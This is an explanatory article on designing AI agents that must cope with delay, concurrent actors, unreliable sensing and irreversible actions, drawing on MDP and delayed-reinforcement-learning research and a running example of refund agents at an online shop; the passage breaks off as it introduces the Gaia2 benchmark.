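# Designing agents for concurrency, delay, sensor failure and irreversible actions

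## What do simple models of an agent assume about time, sensing and action?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Robots, spacecraft and programs built around language models all run some form of this cycle, called the agent loop. Most theory about how an agent should choose assumes that everything outside the agent stays the same until it acts. Deployed agents seldom work under such conditions. Their surroundings change while they compute, their information arrives late or wrong, other programs and people act on the same things, and some of their actions cannot be undone.

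A customer tells an online shop that her $500 order arrived damaged. The shop's customer-service agent, a language model with access to the shop's software, reads the order record, sees that she has paid and hasn't been refunded, and issues a $500 refund through a payment service. In the meantime, the customer can act on the same order, for instance by disputing the charge with her bank. A second agent, which processes returned parcels and also has permission to issue refunds, can act on it too.

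### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts:

- S, a set of states of the world. For the refund agent, a state might be "paid, no refund yet".
- A, a set of actions, such as reading the record, issuing the refund or writing to the customer.
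- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Issuing the refund might lead to "refunded" with probability 0.99 and leave the order unchanged with probability 0.01, because the payment service sometimes declines.
- R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s.

The agent and environment then take turns. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* represents this as a sequence of states, actions and rewards: S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

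The name comes from the Markov property, under which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement that the state include anything from the past that affects the future. If it matters that somebody sent a refund request a minute ago, the state must include the fact that the request is on its way. Many apparent limits of the model are therefore limits of the state that somebody chose to write down.

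### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues drop that assumption with the partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. In their example, a corridor in an office building sometimes looks like a corner to a robot's sensors.

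Since the robot cannot read off its position, it keeps a belief state b, a probability for every state it might be in. After each action and observation it computes a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the agent to a particular state. The factor O then gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

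A small example from the same paper shows how an agent updates its belief about where it is. Four cells lie in a row, with a goal in the third. The other three cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. At the start, the agent gives each of the three plain cells a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again, still sees no goal, and now gives the easternmost cell a probability of 0.736, because it was probably against the wall all along. The agent can infer its likely position from these two observations only because it knows how often moves fail and what each cell looks like. POMDPs are computationally much harder to solve than MDPs, as Poole and Mackworth note in their textbook *Foundations of Computational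 Agents*.

### Four assumptions, and which of them the mathematics needs

People who use these models usually take four things for granted:

1. The environment waits while the agent decides.
2. Observations are current, and their errors follow a known model.
3. One activity happens at a time.
4. An action takes effect at once, and a correction or a reset can follow a mistake.

The assumption that the environment waits while the agent decides often goes unmentioned. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists the key assumptions of the MDP as full observation, the Markov property and stationarity, meaning that the probabilities and rewards do not drift over time. None of these concerns the time a decision takes. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (Zhao, 2020) does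 cover it, under the heading "Implicit Pause-able Environment Assumption".

An MDP does not require the environment to stand still while the agent chooses an action. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) write that MDPs are "often used in a way that wrongfully assumes" this. They prove that an ordinary MDP can reproduce an interaction in which the environment changes while the agent chooses, provided that the state also includes the action the agent has already chosen. Sutton and Barto likewise allow a time step to be any stage of decision making, with no fixed length in seconds.

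The assumption that the world stays still while an agent decides appears mostly in software. The generic simulator in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) gives every agent its observation, collects every agent's action, and only then updates the world. An agent can therefore deliberate for any length of time without the world changing. When there are several agents, they all decide from the same state, so none can act while another is partway through an action. The textbook adds that an agent that works in a simulator should work in a real environment with the same kinds of observations and actions. That condition is too weak, because two environments can match in both respects and still differ in whether they change while the agent deliberates. The same chapter distinguishes static environments from dynamic ones, which change during deliberation, and classes taxi driving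 as dynamic, but the sample code does not represent this distinction.

**Current observations with known errors.** Observations also need not be current. Sutton and Barto describe a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes chemicals, in which the state consists of sensor readings, "perhaps filtered and delayed". Kaelbling and colleagues note in a footnote that observations may depend on the previous state of the world, and that a modeller can convert such a problem into the usual form by adding states. The usual form can also represent a sensor that might break, if the state includes whether the sensor is working or frozen.

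Of the four assumptions, the known error model comes closest to being a true requirement of the formalism, because a belief update needs some observation function. A designer can add the sensor's condition to the state, but must then supply the probability that a working sensor freezes and the readings that a frozen one gives. The agent can learn these from experience instead, but it will have few examples of a fault that almost never occurs.

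An MDP has one decision-maker, who takes one action per step. Other processes can still be included in the transition probabilities, as rain can be in the update of Russell and Norvig's simulator. This works well for rain, but a second agent has a memory and perhaps a half-finished request, and both have to be in the state before its next move becomes predictable. If it also changes its behaviour in response to the first agent's policy, no fixed set of probabilities describes it. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.2*, accordingly list the number of agents as a dimension of difficulty separate from uncertainty about sensing and about effects, and a designer can relax these simplifications in any combination.

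**Immediate effects and second chances.** A model can represent an action with a delayed effect simply by adding an entry to the state that marks the action as in progress. The agent gets a second chance when its experience is split into episodes. In Sutton and Barto's account, each episode ends in a terminal state, followed by a reset to a standard starting state or one drawn at random from a standard set. Their chapter also covers tasks that continue without a break, so the model's definition does not require resets.

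In one of the chapter's examples, the agent can recover from any mistake. A robot collects empty cans and earns one point for each. If it keeps searching on a low battery, the battery may run out, in which case somebody rescues and recharges the robot and it receives a reward of −3. This is the worst possible outcome, and it only cancels the points from three cans. The equations would still hold if the model included a state that no action leads out of. But an agent trained only with resets has never had to deal with the consequences of its actions in an earlier episode.

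So an enlarged state can represent delay, most failures and a good part of concurrency, but it grows quickly. If an order can be paid, cancelled, refunded or disputed, recording the status the agent last read alongside the true one gives 16 combinations. The agent's own refund request can be unsent, on its way or complete, which raises the total to 48, and the same three stages for the second agent's request raise it to 144. With three actions, a table of transition probabilities grows from 12 rows to 432. The larger problem is also partially observed, because adding the second agent's request to the state does not let the refund agent see it.

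### The language-model loop

Agents built on language models developed separately from the robots of the 1990s, but their basic loop is much the same. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop for the company's coding agent. A program sends a prompt to the model, which produces either a final response or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This continues until the model stops requesting tools. A single turn of conversation can contain hundreds of calls.

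The plain form of this loop (read, reason, call one tool, wait for the result) makes all four assumptions. New information enters only as the output of a call, so nothing reaches the model while it is reasoning. A record that the agent read forty calls ago stays in the prompt as ordinary text, and nothing marks it as old unless somebody added a timestamp. Tool output comes without an error rate. The loop handles one call before it considers the next, and it takes a success message to mean that the action had its intended effect.

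Research on these agents mostly formalises them in the same way. In *EvoBelief* (2026), which concerns agents that learn how their environment behaves, the world changes state after each action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on models that predict what a tool will return, treats a terminal or an operating system as an internal state that changes with each of the agent's actions. *EvoBelief* allows the environment's response rules to change during deployment, but neither description lets the state change while the agent is still deciding. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the environments in use are still mostly static, with short tasks and a closed set of possibilities.

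For much of the work these agents do, it is reasonable to assume that the world waits while the agent thinks. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* that code and most computer environments do not change when nobody acts on them. In other settings, as Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, hazards emerge and other agents act while the agent is still reasoning. To measure how much the assumption can hurt performance there, Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model to play the video games Frogger and Snake in versions that waited for each move. They then tested it in versions that advanced after the model had generated a set number of tokens (word fragments), whether or not it had chosen a move. At the fastest speed, 50 tokens per update, it lost at least 97% of its reward.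 On the Snake tasks it had trained for, it scored 0.02 at that speed, while the same starting model scored 0.55 after training in a game that did not wait. Much of the loss therefore comes from the training conditions and not from the model's size. These figures are weak evidence about agents at a refund desk, where an order changes over minutes or days and a pause does not usually cause failure.

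### Where the refund goes wrong

The refund agent is slower-paced than Snake, and each of the four assumptions can still fail it.

The environment can change while the agent is working. The agent reads the record and spends half a minute composing its request and a reply to the customer. Meanwhile, the customer opens a dispute with her bank. The agent then issues the refund based on a record that was accurate before the dispute.

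The observation can be wrong in a way that no error model covers. Before paying a refund, the agent checks the shop's software for earlier refunds on the order. The lookup fails and returns an empty list, just as it would for an order that has never had a refund. The agent has no information about how often this happens.

The second agent is also at work. It scans the returned parcel, reads the same "no refund yet" and issues its own $500 refund. Both agents have followed their instructions, but the shop has paid $1,000 in total.

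Finally, the payment service accepts the agent's refund request at once but moves the money some hours later. An agent that checks the account in between finds no refund and may well send another. By the time someone at the shop notices, the money is in the customer's bank account. The shop can write to her and ask for it back, but no reset can restore the morning's state.

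## How does delay change the decision problem?

Two of the refund agent's mistakes come from delay: it acted on an outdated record, and later it overlooked a refund that was still on its way. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) separates three sources of such latency:

- Observation delay is the time before news of a state reaches the agent. The shop's record may show a bank dispute only some minutes after the customer opens it.
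- Computation delay, or inference delay, is the time the agent takes to choose. For the refund agent, this was half a minute.
- Execution delay is the time between issuing an action and its effect. With a refund, it lasts until the money moves.

Rewards can also be delayed. According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023), this usually affects how fast an agent learns rather than how well it eventually performs.

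*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) points out that delay does no harm if the state stays the same between observation and execution. The Go program AlphaGo took more than 30 seconds over its first move, but the board did not change in the meantime. By contrast, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

### A model in which the world moves while the agent chooses

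Ramstedt and Pal built their real-time model for computation delay. It is easiest to understand beside the turn-based one. In the turn-based model, the environment applies the chosen action a to the same state s that the agent observed. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, the next state s′ has probability

Pr(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s, a, s′) π(a | s)

In the real-time model, state and action advance together. The environment moves from s to s′ under an action a that the agent chose one step earlier. During that same step, the agent computes its next action a′:

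Pr(s′, a′ | s, a) = T(s, a, s′) π(a′ | s, a)

The agent therefore chooses the new action based on the old state, but the action takes effect only in the new one. Suppose the car's agent needs one step, a tenth of a second, to choose. It sees an obstacle 30 metres ahead and decides to brake, but the brakes come on at 28 metres instead of at 30, as they would in the turn-based model. The policy also takes the current action a as an input, because the agent has to know what the car is doing while it chooses.

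The agent has exactly one step to choose an action. If it finishes early, the action waits for the next observation. If it needs longer, a designer has to split the computation into stages that each fit into one step. The next section covers how long the agent should compute. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds to the model's definition a default behaviour that controls the system between the agent's actions.

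A single step of delay can hurt a standard learning algorithm. Ramstedt and Pal tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous control, on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to move. SAC did worse in the real-time versions than in the turn-based ones, where the simulation pauses while the agent chooses an action. They attribute this to SAC having to learn from data that each action takes effect one step later, which the designer already knew. Their own algorithm, RTAC, has this knowledge built in. In the real-time versions, it learned faster than SAC and reached higher returns. On four of six tasks, real-time RTAC even beat turn-based SAC. Ramstedt and Pal credit this to RTAC's use of a single neural network both to choose actions and to estimate their value, so the result does not show that the delay was harmless.

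### The augmented state

The real-time model covers a delay of one step. To extend it, suppose that observations always arrive d steps late. At time t, the newest state the agent has seen is s(t−d). Since then the environment has gone through d transitions, each under an action that the agent itself issued and can remember. By the Markov property, nothing from before s(t−d) helps to predict what followed. The agent's whole relevant knowledge is therefore the last observed state plus the d actions issued since:

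x(t) = (s(t−d), a(t−d), a(t−d+1), …, a(t−1))

This augmented state restores the Markov property. After the agent issues a(t), the next reading, s(t−d+1), arrives with the probability that T gives for the previous reading and the oldest action on the list. That action then drops off the list, and a(t) joins at the other end. The new augmented state therefore depends only on the previous one and a(t), so the delayed problem is again an ordinary MDP. Liotet traces this result to Bertsekas (1987) for execution delay and to Altman and Nain (1992) for observation delay.

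The agent can also compute a belief about the present state by starting from s(t−d) and applying T once for each action on the list. This is the POMDP update from the previous section without the observation-based correction, because no observation arrives along the way. The expected reward for an action is its average reward over that belief.

For the refund agent, the augmented state is the record it last read plus the requests it has sent since. If the agent kept a list of those requests, it would not mistake a pending refund for a missing one. But the list would not include the second agent's refund, because it contains only the first agent's own requests.

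With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of d steps, there are |S| × |A|^d augmented states. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is 102,400 at a delay of 5 steps and about 105 million at 10. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) proves that policy iteration, a planning algorithm that repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy, can need a number of rounds proportional to the number of augmented states. In one of its experiments, an agent that learned a value for every augmented state of a small maze ran out of memory at delays above 15 steps.

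### What the augmented state cannot restore

The augmented state holds everything the agent can know about the present, which may be very little. Take a door that is either open or shut and that changes with probability 0.1 at every step, whatever the agent does. Let c be the chance that a reading of the door is still right. One step later it is right if it was right and the door stayed put, or if it was wrong and the door changed:

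0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c

The gap between c and one half therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each step. A fresh reading starts at c = 1, so a reading d steps old is still right with probability (1 + 0.8^d)/2. That is 0.90 after one step, about 0.66 after five and about 0.55 after ten, when the reading is hardly better than a coin toss. The list of actions does not help, because none of the actions affects the door.

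Derman and colleagues analyse a nearly identical world with two states, where the state changes with a probability p of at least one half and the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the state. With a delay of m steps, the best fixed rule earns an average of (1 + (2p − 1)^m)/2 per step. At p = 0.9 this gives the same figures as the door, because a state that nearly always changes is as predictable as one that nearly always stays the same, provided the agent counts the steps. At p = 1 the delay does not reduce the reward. The loss therefore depends on both the length of the delay and how random the changes are during it. Liotet proves more generally that lengthening a constant delay cannot raise the best achievable return.

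### When observation delay and execution delay are equivalent

With an observation delay of d steps, the agent knows the state from d steps ago and chooses an action to execute now. With an execution delay of d steps, it knows the current state and chooses an action to execute d steps later. In both cases, d known actions separate the last observed state from the state in which the chosen action takes effect, and the augmented state has the same form. The two kinds of delay also add up, so two steps of observation delay and three of execution delay pose the same problem as five steps of either, a result that Liotet credits to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003). *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* includes computation delay in the same sum.

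Observation delay and execution delay are equivalent only under certain conditions, and the easiest to overlook is the timing of rewards. If states arrive late but rewards arrive immediately, the agent can learn something from each reward about a present state it cannot yet see. In the door world, for example, it could infer exactly where the door is from a reward of 1. Under execution delay, an immediate reward adds no such information because the agent already sees the present state. Researchers who treat the two delays as one therefore usually assume that reward and observation arrive together.

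Computation also has to fit within a step. If it takes longer, a new state arrives before the agent has chosen its previous action, which leaves a gap in the list of issued actions. The agent must also be unable to withdraw an action once it has issued it. An agent that could recall a queued payment would be better off with execution delay than with observation delay, where the payment goes through at once. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) extends the question of equivalence to several agents, each with a possibly different type and length of delay.

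### Why random delays are harder

Delays over a real network vary. Liotet gives the example of a flying robot that exchanges observations and control policies with a computer over WiFi. When the delay varies, the augmented state must also include the current delay. *Mean-field games of speedy information access with observation costs* (2023), in which agents can reduce their delay at a cost, defines the augmented state as the current delay, the state observed with that delay and the actions applied since that state.

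A variable delay adds little to the number of augmented states. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, a constant delay of five steps gives 102,400 augmented states, and a delay of anywhere from one to five steps gives 136,400. A harder problem is that the agent may not know which delay applies. It then cannot tell in which state an action will take effect, and two actions may take effect at the same moment. If readings carry no timestamps, the agent also does not know which is the newest.

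Readings can also arrive in the wrong order or several at a time. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025), this is harmless when each observation shows the full state, because the agent can keep the newest and ignore the rest. It matters when observations are partial. A late reading may then contain something that the newer ones lack, so the agent has to insert it at the right point in its history and recompute its belief from there. (A reading that never arrives is a sensor failure, which a later section covers.)

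The simplest way to handle a varying delay is to make it constant. A designer who knows the maximum delay can hold every message until that much time has passed since it was sent, and the methods for constant delay then apply. However, the agent then always works with the maximum delay. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* criticises such fixed buffers as too conservative and instead uses an "interaction layer" that selects the final action once the delay is known.

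### Waiting and predicting

An agent can also deal with delay by waiting. A common workaround in robotics is to issue actions that have no effect while the delayed observation is on its way. The refund agent would send one request and then wait for the bank's confirmation. Waiting is sensible where the world changes slowly and a pause does little harm, but a falling robot has no action that would hold its state steady while it waits.

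Where waiting would hurt performance too much, the agent can predict the present state and act on the prediction. Derman and colleagues' Delayed-Q algorithm does this by learning a forward model, a network or table that predicts the next state from a state and an action. The agent starts from the last state it knows and runs the model once for each queued action. It then picks the action that would be best in the predicted state if there were no delay. It therefore learns action values for ordinary states, whose number does not grow with the delay.

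The experiments compared Delayed-Q with an agent that ignores the delay and with one that learns on the augmented state. The tasks were mazes, two balancing and swinging tasks (CartPole and Acrobot) and eight Atari games, with delays of up to 25 steps. Delayed-Q came first in 39 of 42 experiments. The agent that ignored the delay failed in every maze run with a delay. In a noisy version of CartPole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart, it did very badly even with a delay of 5 steps. The augmented-state agent coped moderately well up to 15 steps, and Delayed-Q still did well at 25.

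Learning to predict Atari game images was too hard, so Derman and colleagues used the game simulator itself as the forward model. Their Atari results therefore show how much a nearly perfect prediction helps, but not whether an agent could learn to make one. On noisy CartPole, where the agent did learn its own model, a perfect model would have raised the reward by an estimated 20 to 30%.

A single prediction can also mislead even if the model is good. Derman and colleagues describe an object that starts at zero and drifts at random, but tends to keep going in the direction it has moved. After a long delay, it is almost certainly far to the left or far to the right, but a single best estimate can still be zero. If one action is better when the object is near zero and another when it is far away, an agent relying on that estimate will choose the wrong one. A full belief over positions would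 avoid this mistake but takes more computation.

### Does the agent need to remember its queue?

A theoretical result in the same paper seems to make the augmented state unnecessary. The paper defines a Markov policy as one that chooses an action from the observed state alone. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, while a non-stationary policy may change it over time. In an ordinary MDP, a stationary Markov policy can achieve the best possible return. Derman and colleagues show that this fails under execution delay, and conclude that non-stationary Markov policies are enough. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (2024) proves a similar theorem for random execution delays.

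The 2021 theorem shows that for any policy that uses the full history, some Markov policy produces the same combinations of action and state, where the state is the one in which the agent chose the action. But the reward depends on the state in which the action takes effect, which the queued actions help determine, so the two policies may still earn different rewards. Suppose an agent has to match a flickering signal with one action and then repeat that action. When it chooses the second action, the signal may have changed and the first action may still be in the queue. The current signal and the time are therefore not always enough to determine which action to repeat.

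Delayed-Q avoids this problem because it uses the queue of pending actions to make its prediction. Derman and colleagues call its policy non-stationary because the same state can lead to different actions at different times, depending on what is in the queue. The safer lesson from their work is that an agent should remember its pending actions but need not learn a separate value for every possible list of them.

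### Imitating an expert that has no delay

Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, first train an expert in a version of the task without delay. They then train a learner, which receives only the augmented state, to choose the action that the expert would take in the true present state. The expert controls the system in the first round, after which the learner takes over and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the learner reaches. The learner takes control because a learner that only watched the expert would never see how to recover from its own mistakes.

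With a delay of d, a learner that copies the expert perfectly falls short of it by at most 2d × L_T × L_Q × L_π / (1 − γ). L_T limits how far the state can move in one step, L_π how sharply the expert's action changes with the state, and L_Q how sharply the value changes with the action. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The bound grows in proportion to the delay and is smaller for an expert whose actions change less sharply with the state.

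The experiments used a delay of 5 steps on a pendulum task and four MuJoCo tasks. The method, DIDA, learned faster than the alternatives on every task except the pendulum, where SAC on the augmented state learned about as fast. On two MuJoCo tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher, DIDA's final performance was far below its expert's. Liotet and colleagues suspect that the cause is the random actions that fill the queue at the start, which can leave the simulated cheetah on its head before the agent gains control. They also tested DIDA on historical euro–dollar prices, with one decision a minute and orders that took effect 10 seconds late. It made a profit in the test year, 2019, after accounting for the gap between buying and selling prices.

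Imitation requires an expert that can practise without delay, usually in a simulator. A more basic weakness is that the learner does not know the present state, so it mixes the expert's actions in proportion to its belief. The expert sees the present state and never needs to hedge, so the learner has no example of hedging to copy. Suppose a refund expert always knows whether an order is still unpaid, and pays or declines accordingly. A learner that is 66% sure the order is unpaid would pay in 66% of such cases. It may be better to check the order again, but the expert never had a reason to do so.

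### Compressing the augmented state

Many augmented states are effectively equivalent. In an empty corridor, for example, a robot that moves left and then right ends up in the same place as one that moves right and then left. In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) merge all augmented states that lead to the same belief about the present. When the environment is deterministic, each belief is a single state, so at most |S| merged states remain. This reduces the 102,400 augmented states of the earlier example to 100 or fewer, and the agent can still find an optimal policy. In a random environment, two beliefs are rarely identical, so the method merges states whose beliefs are close, and Lee and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting loss.

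Their practical version, D²HPG, takes a shortcut. Every state does arrive eventually, so the agent can work out afterwards which action took effect in which state. It uses these reconstructed steps to train a policy as if there were no delay, and brings the delayed policy into line with it. Lee and colleagues tested D²HPG on six MuJoCo tasks against versions of most of the remedies above. These are the average returns over training on HalfCheetah, where SAC without any delay scored 8,608:

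| Approach | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| SAC, predicting the present state | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| SAC on the full augmented state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| Imitating a delay-free policy (VDPO) | 4,820 | 3,329 | 2,342 |
| Simplified value estimates (BPQL) | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| D²HPG | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

D²HPG uses BPQL as a component, so the difference between the last two rows is roughly what the new method adds, which is almost nothing at 5 steps and 43% at 20. At 20 steps, D²HPG had the highest average on all six tasks. At 5 and 10 steps, VDPO did better on two of them. Prediction did much worse here than in the experiments of Derman and colleagues, although the algorithms and most of the tasks differ. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors that build up as the model uses its own predictions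 as input. On a pendulum task, the predicting agent's score fell from 926 at 5 steps to 68 at 20.

The shortcut is exact only in a deterministic environment. To see how much randomness it tolerates, Lee and colleagues added noise to the agent's actions on five tasks with a delay of 10 steps. With noise of 5% of the largest possible action, D²HPG kept at least 90% of its noise-free score. At 10%, it kept 65% to 84%, and on three of the five tasks it lost a larger share than BPQL did. The method also assumes a fixed delay, and Lee and colleagues leave random delays to future work.

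## How long should an agent think while its environment keeps changing?

The methods in the previous section all take the length of a delay as given. But part of the delay is the agent's own computation, which the agent can shorten or extend. Longer computation often produces a better decision, but it also gives the environment more time to change before the decision takes effect.

To balance the two, an agent has to be able to stop early and still have an answer. An anytime algorithm makes this possible because it finds a usable answer quickly and keeps improving it for as long as it runs. For example, a route planner might find a route within a tenth of a second and replace it each time it finds a shorter one. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) traces such algorithms back to work by Dean and Boddy (1988), among others.

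Russell and Wefald (1991) are credited with a practical definition of the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing it. Here that cost includes the cost of acting later. The agent should keep computing while this value is positive, and then act. Computation that cannot change the agent's choice has no value. For example, if the refund agent already knows that an order is too old for a refund, it gains nothing by working out the exact amount.

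A language model's reasoning is usually not an anytime algorithm, meaning one that can be stopped early and still return a usable answer. In the plain agent loop, the model makes its tool call only after reasoning, so a program that interrupts the reasoning gets no action.

### A worked example

Suppose that a decision reached after t seconds of thinking has the quality

q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2)

on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the chance of its still being relevant at that moment is

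r(t) = e^(−t/10)

If an outdated decision is worth nothing, the expected value of thinking for t seconds is the product of the two:

V(t) = (1 − e^(−t/2)) × e^(−t/10) = e^(−t/10) − e^(−3t/5)

This is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives e^(t/2) = 6. The best thinking time is therefore 2 ln 6, or about 3.6 seconds. By then the decision has a quality of 0.83 and a 70% chance of still being relevant, for a value of 0.58. An agent that acts after one second gets 0.36, about the same as one that thinks for ten seconds, which gets 0.37.

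With the same numbers, the value of further thinking falls over time. Going from one second of thinking to two adds 0.16 to the expected value, while going from three to four adds only 0.004. A fifth second reduces it by 0.02, so the agent should act before then.

If relevance decays twice as fast, as e^(−t/5), the best time to stop is 2 ln 3.5, or about 2.5 seconds, and the value falls to 0.43. The agent should also stop earlier if an outdated decision does harm. At the original decay rate, if acting on an outdated decision has a value of −1 instead of 0, making it as bad as a perfect decision is good, the best time falls from 3.6 seconds to 2 ln 3, or about 2.2 seconds.

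More generally, if quality has time constant a and relevance has time constant b (2 and 10 seconds in the example), the best thinking time is a × ln(1 + b/a). If the refund agent's record of an order has a time constant of one day, the best time is about 21 seconds. Thinking for half a minute instead would make little difference, since the order would change in that time in only about one case in 2,900. In those cases, rereading the record just before paying would help more than thinking faster.

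An agent seldom knows these two curves, and they differ between situations. But it can learn from experience which situations deserve more thought.

### Letting the agent choose its planning budget

Muppidi and colleagues trained agents to do this in five games. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game advances by one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted. If the agent hasn't submitted one, the game applies a fallback action, which usually does nothing. To avoid the fallback, the agent has a fast way to choose actions as well as a slow one.

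The slow way is a planner modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. A neural network proposes moves, and a search improves on them by simulating many possible continuations. More simulations give better moves but take longer. The fast way, called the reflex policy, uses the same network without the search and takes about two milliseconds.

At each decision point, a small additional network called the gate chooses a planning budget of one to four frames. With a budget of four, the reflex policy controls the game for three frames while the search runs, and the planned action takes effect in the fourth. The search also simulates those three reflex actions, so it plans for the state in which its action will take effect. The planner runs 32 simulations per frame whatever the budget, so a longer budget concentrates the same total computation on fewer decisions.

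The gate learns from the game's rewards alone. The value of choosing a budget of k frames is the expected reward over those frames plus γ^k times the value of the state the game has reached by then, where γ again sets how much later rewards count. There is no separate penalty for thinking, but an agent that plans for too long ends up in a worse state. Choosing a budget also takes time, which could lead to an endless regress of planning how long to plan. Muppidi and colleagues avoid this by choosing the budget with a single pass through the gate, which takes far less time than a search.

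In the other two games, Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board doesn't change and the reflex policy makes no moves while a player searches, but the player's clock runs down. A player whose clock runs out must continue with the network's unsearched moves instead of losing.

The table compares the gate with the best budget that an agent could use at every step. The figures for the two board games are average results in head-to-head play.

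| Game | Best fixed budget | Budget chosen by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate also beat hand-written rules for the board games, such as always searching as much as possible or saving most of the available time for the middle of the game. Its largest gain was in Tetris, where it used one frame almost exclusively on nearly empty boards and two or four on crowded ones. It never chose three frames, although three was the best fixed budget.

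Danger alone does not determine how long an agent should think. In Muppidi and colleagues' Pac-Man data, the agent used a single frame when a ghost was close and four when the nearest ghost was far away. This contradicts their caption, which says that the agent plans deeply when the state is dangerous or constrained. The worked example can account for both Pac-Man and Tetris. A nearby ghost makes a plan go out of date quickly, so the agent should act soon. On a crowded Tetris board, careful placement improves the decision a great deal, so more thought is worth the delay.

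During training, the simulator measured time only in frames. Muppidi and colleagues tested the method with real computation times by running the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another, without retraining. They tried 45 combinations of game, processor type and frame rate. At nine frames per second, the scores stayed close to those in simulation. The slowest type of processor missed too many deadlines at the highest frame rates.

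The method assumes a perfect simulator of the environment, which exists for Snake but not for the customers of an online shop. Muppidi and colleagues also set the available budgets by hand for each game, and the results depend considerably on the starting version of the planner.

### When to check on a slow operation

Sometimes an agent has nothing left to work out and is only waiting for an operation to finish. Checking too often uses up tool calls and fills its prompt with reports that nothing has changed, but if it checks too rarely, it learns the result late.

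She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, tested whether language models can predict a suitable waiting time. They simulated three operations in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The operations took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average, with random variation. After the start of an operation, the agent could either wait for a number of seconds or check, and a check revealed only whether the operation had finished. She and colleagues scored each attempt as follows, with lower scores being better:

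score = N × e^((T_confirm − T_true) / T_true)

N is the number of checks, T_true is how long the operation took, and T_confirm is when the agent found out that it had finished. Suppose the operation takes 45 seconds. An agent that waits 60 seconds and checks once scores about 1.4. An agent that checks at 40 seconds and again at 50 scores a worse 2.2 or so, although it finds out ten seconds sooner. A single check at about 76 seconds would score as badly as one premature check followed by a perfectly timed one. This scoring makes sense when checks use a lot of resources and a late result does little harm, but it would be wrong for an agent with a deadline.

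Each model made a series of attempts, and its prompt included a record of the earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them. GPT-5.1 chose good wait times from the beginning. Qwen3-Next also scored well, but it waited 60 seconds every time, which happened to suit all three operations.

The researchers had described the strategy in the prompt, which was to start with a long wait and then reduce it by 10 to 20% at a time. Their results show that models can make sensible first guesses and follow such a procedure, but not that models would devise it themselves.

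A longer run with another model, Kimi K2, shows how the procedure can mislead. Over 24 attempts at the three operations, the model shortened its wait for a restart from 90 seconds to 45. The restart still took 45 seconds on average, but the model took its own falling waiting times as a sign that the system had become faster and set its next wait to 40 seconds.

### Gaia2: language models against the clock

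*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measures how much thinking time hurts a language-model agent's performance on everyday tasks. Its 1,120 tasks take place on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The environment is asynchronous, meaning that its clock keeps running while the model generates text, so messages can arrive and bookings can change before the model finishes.

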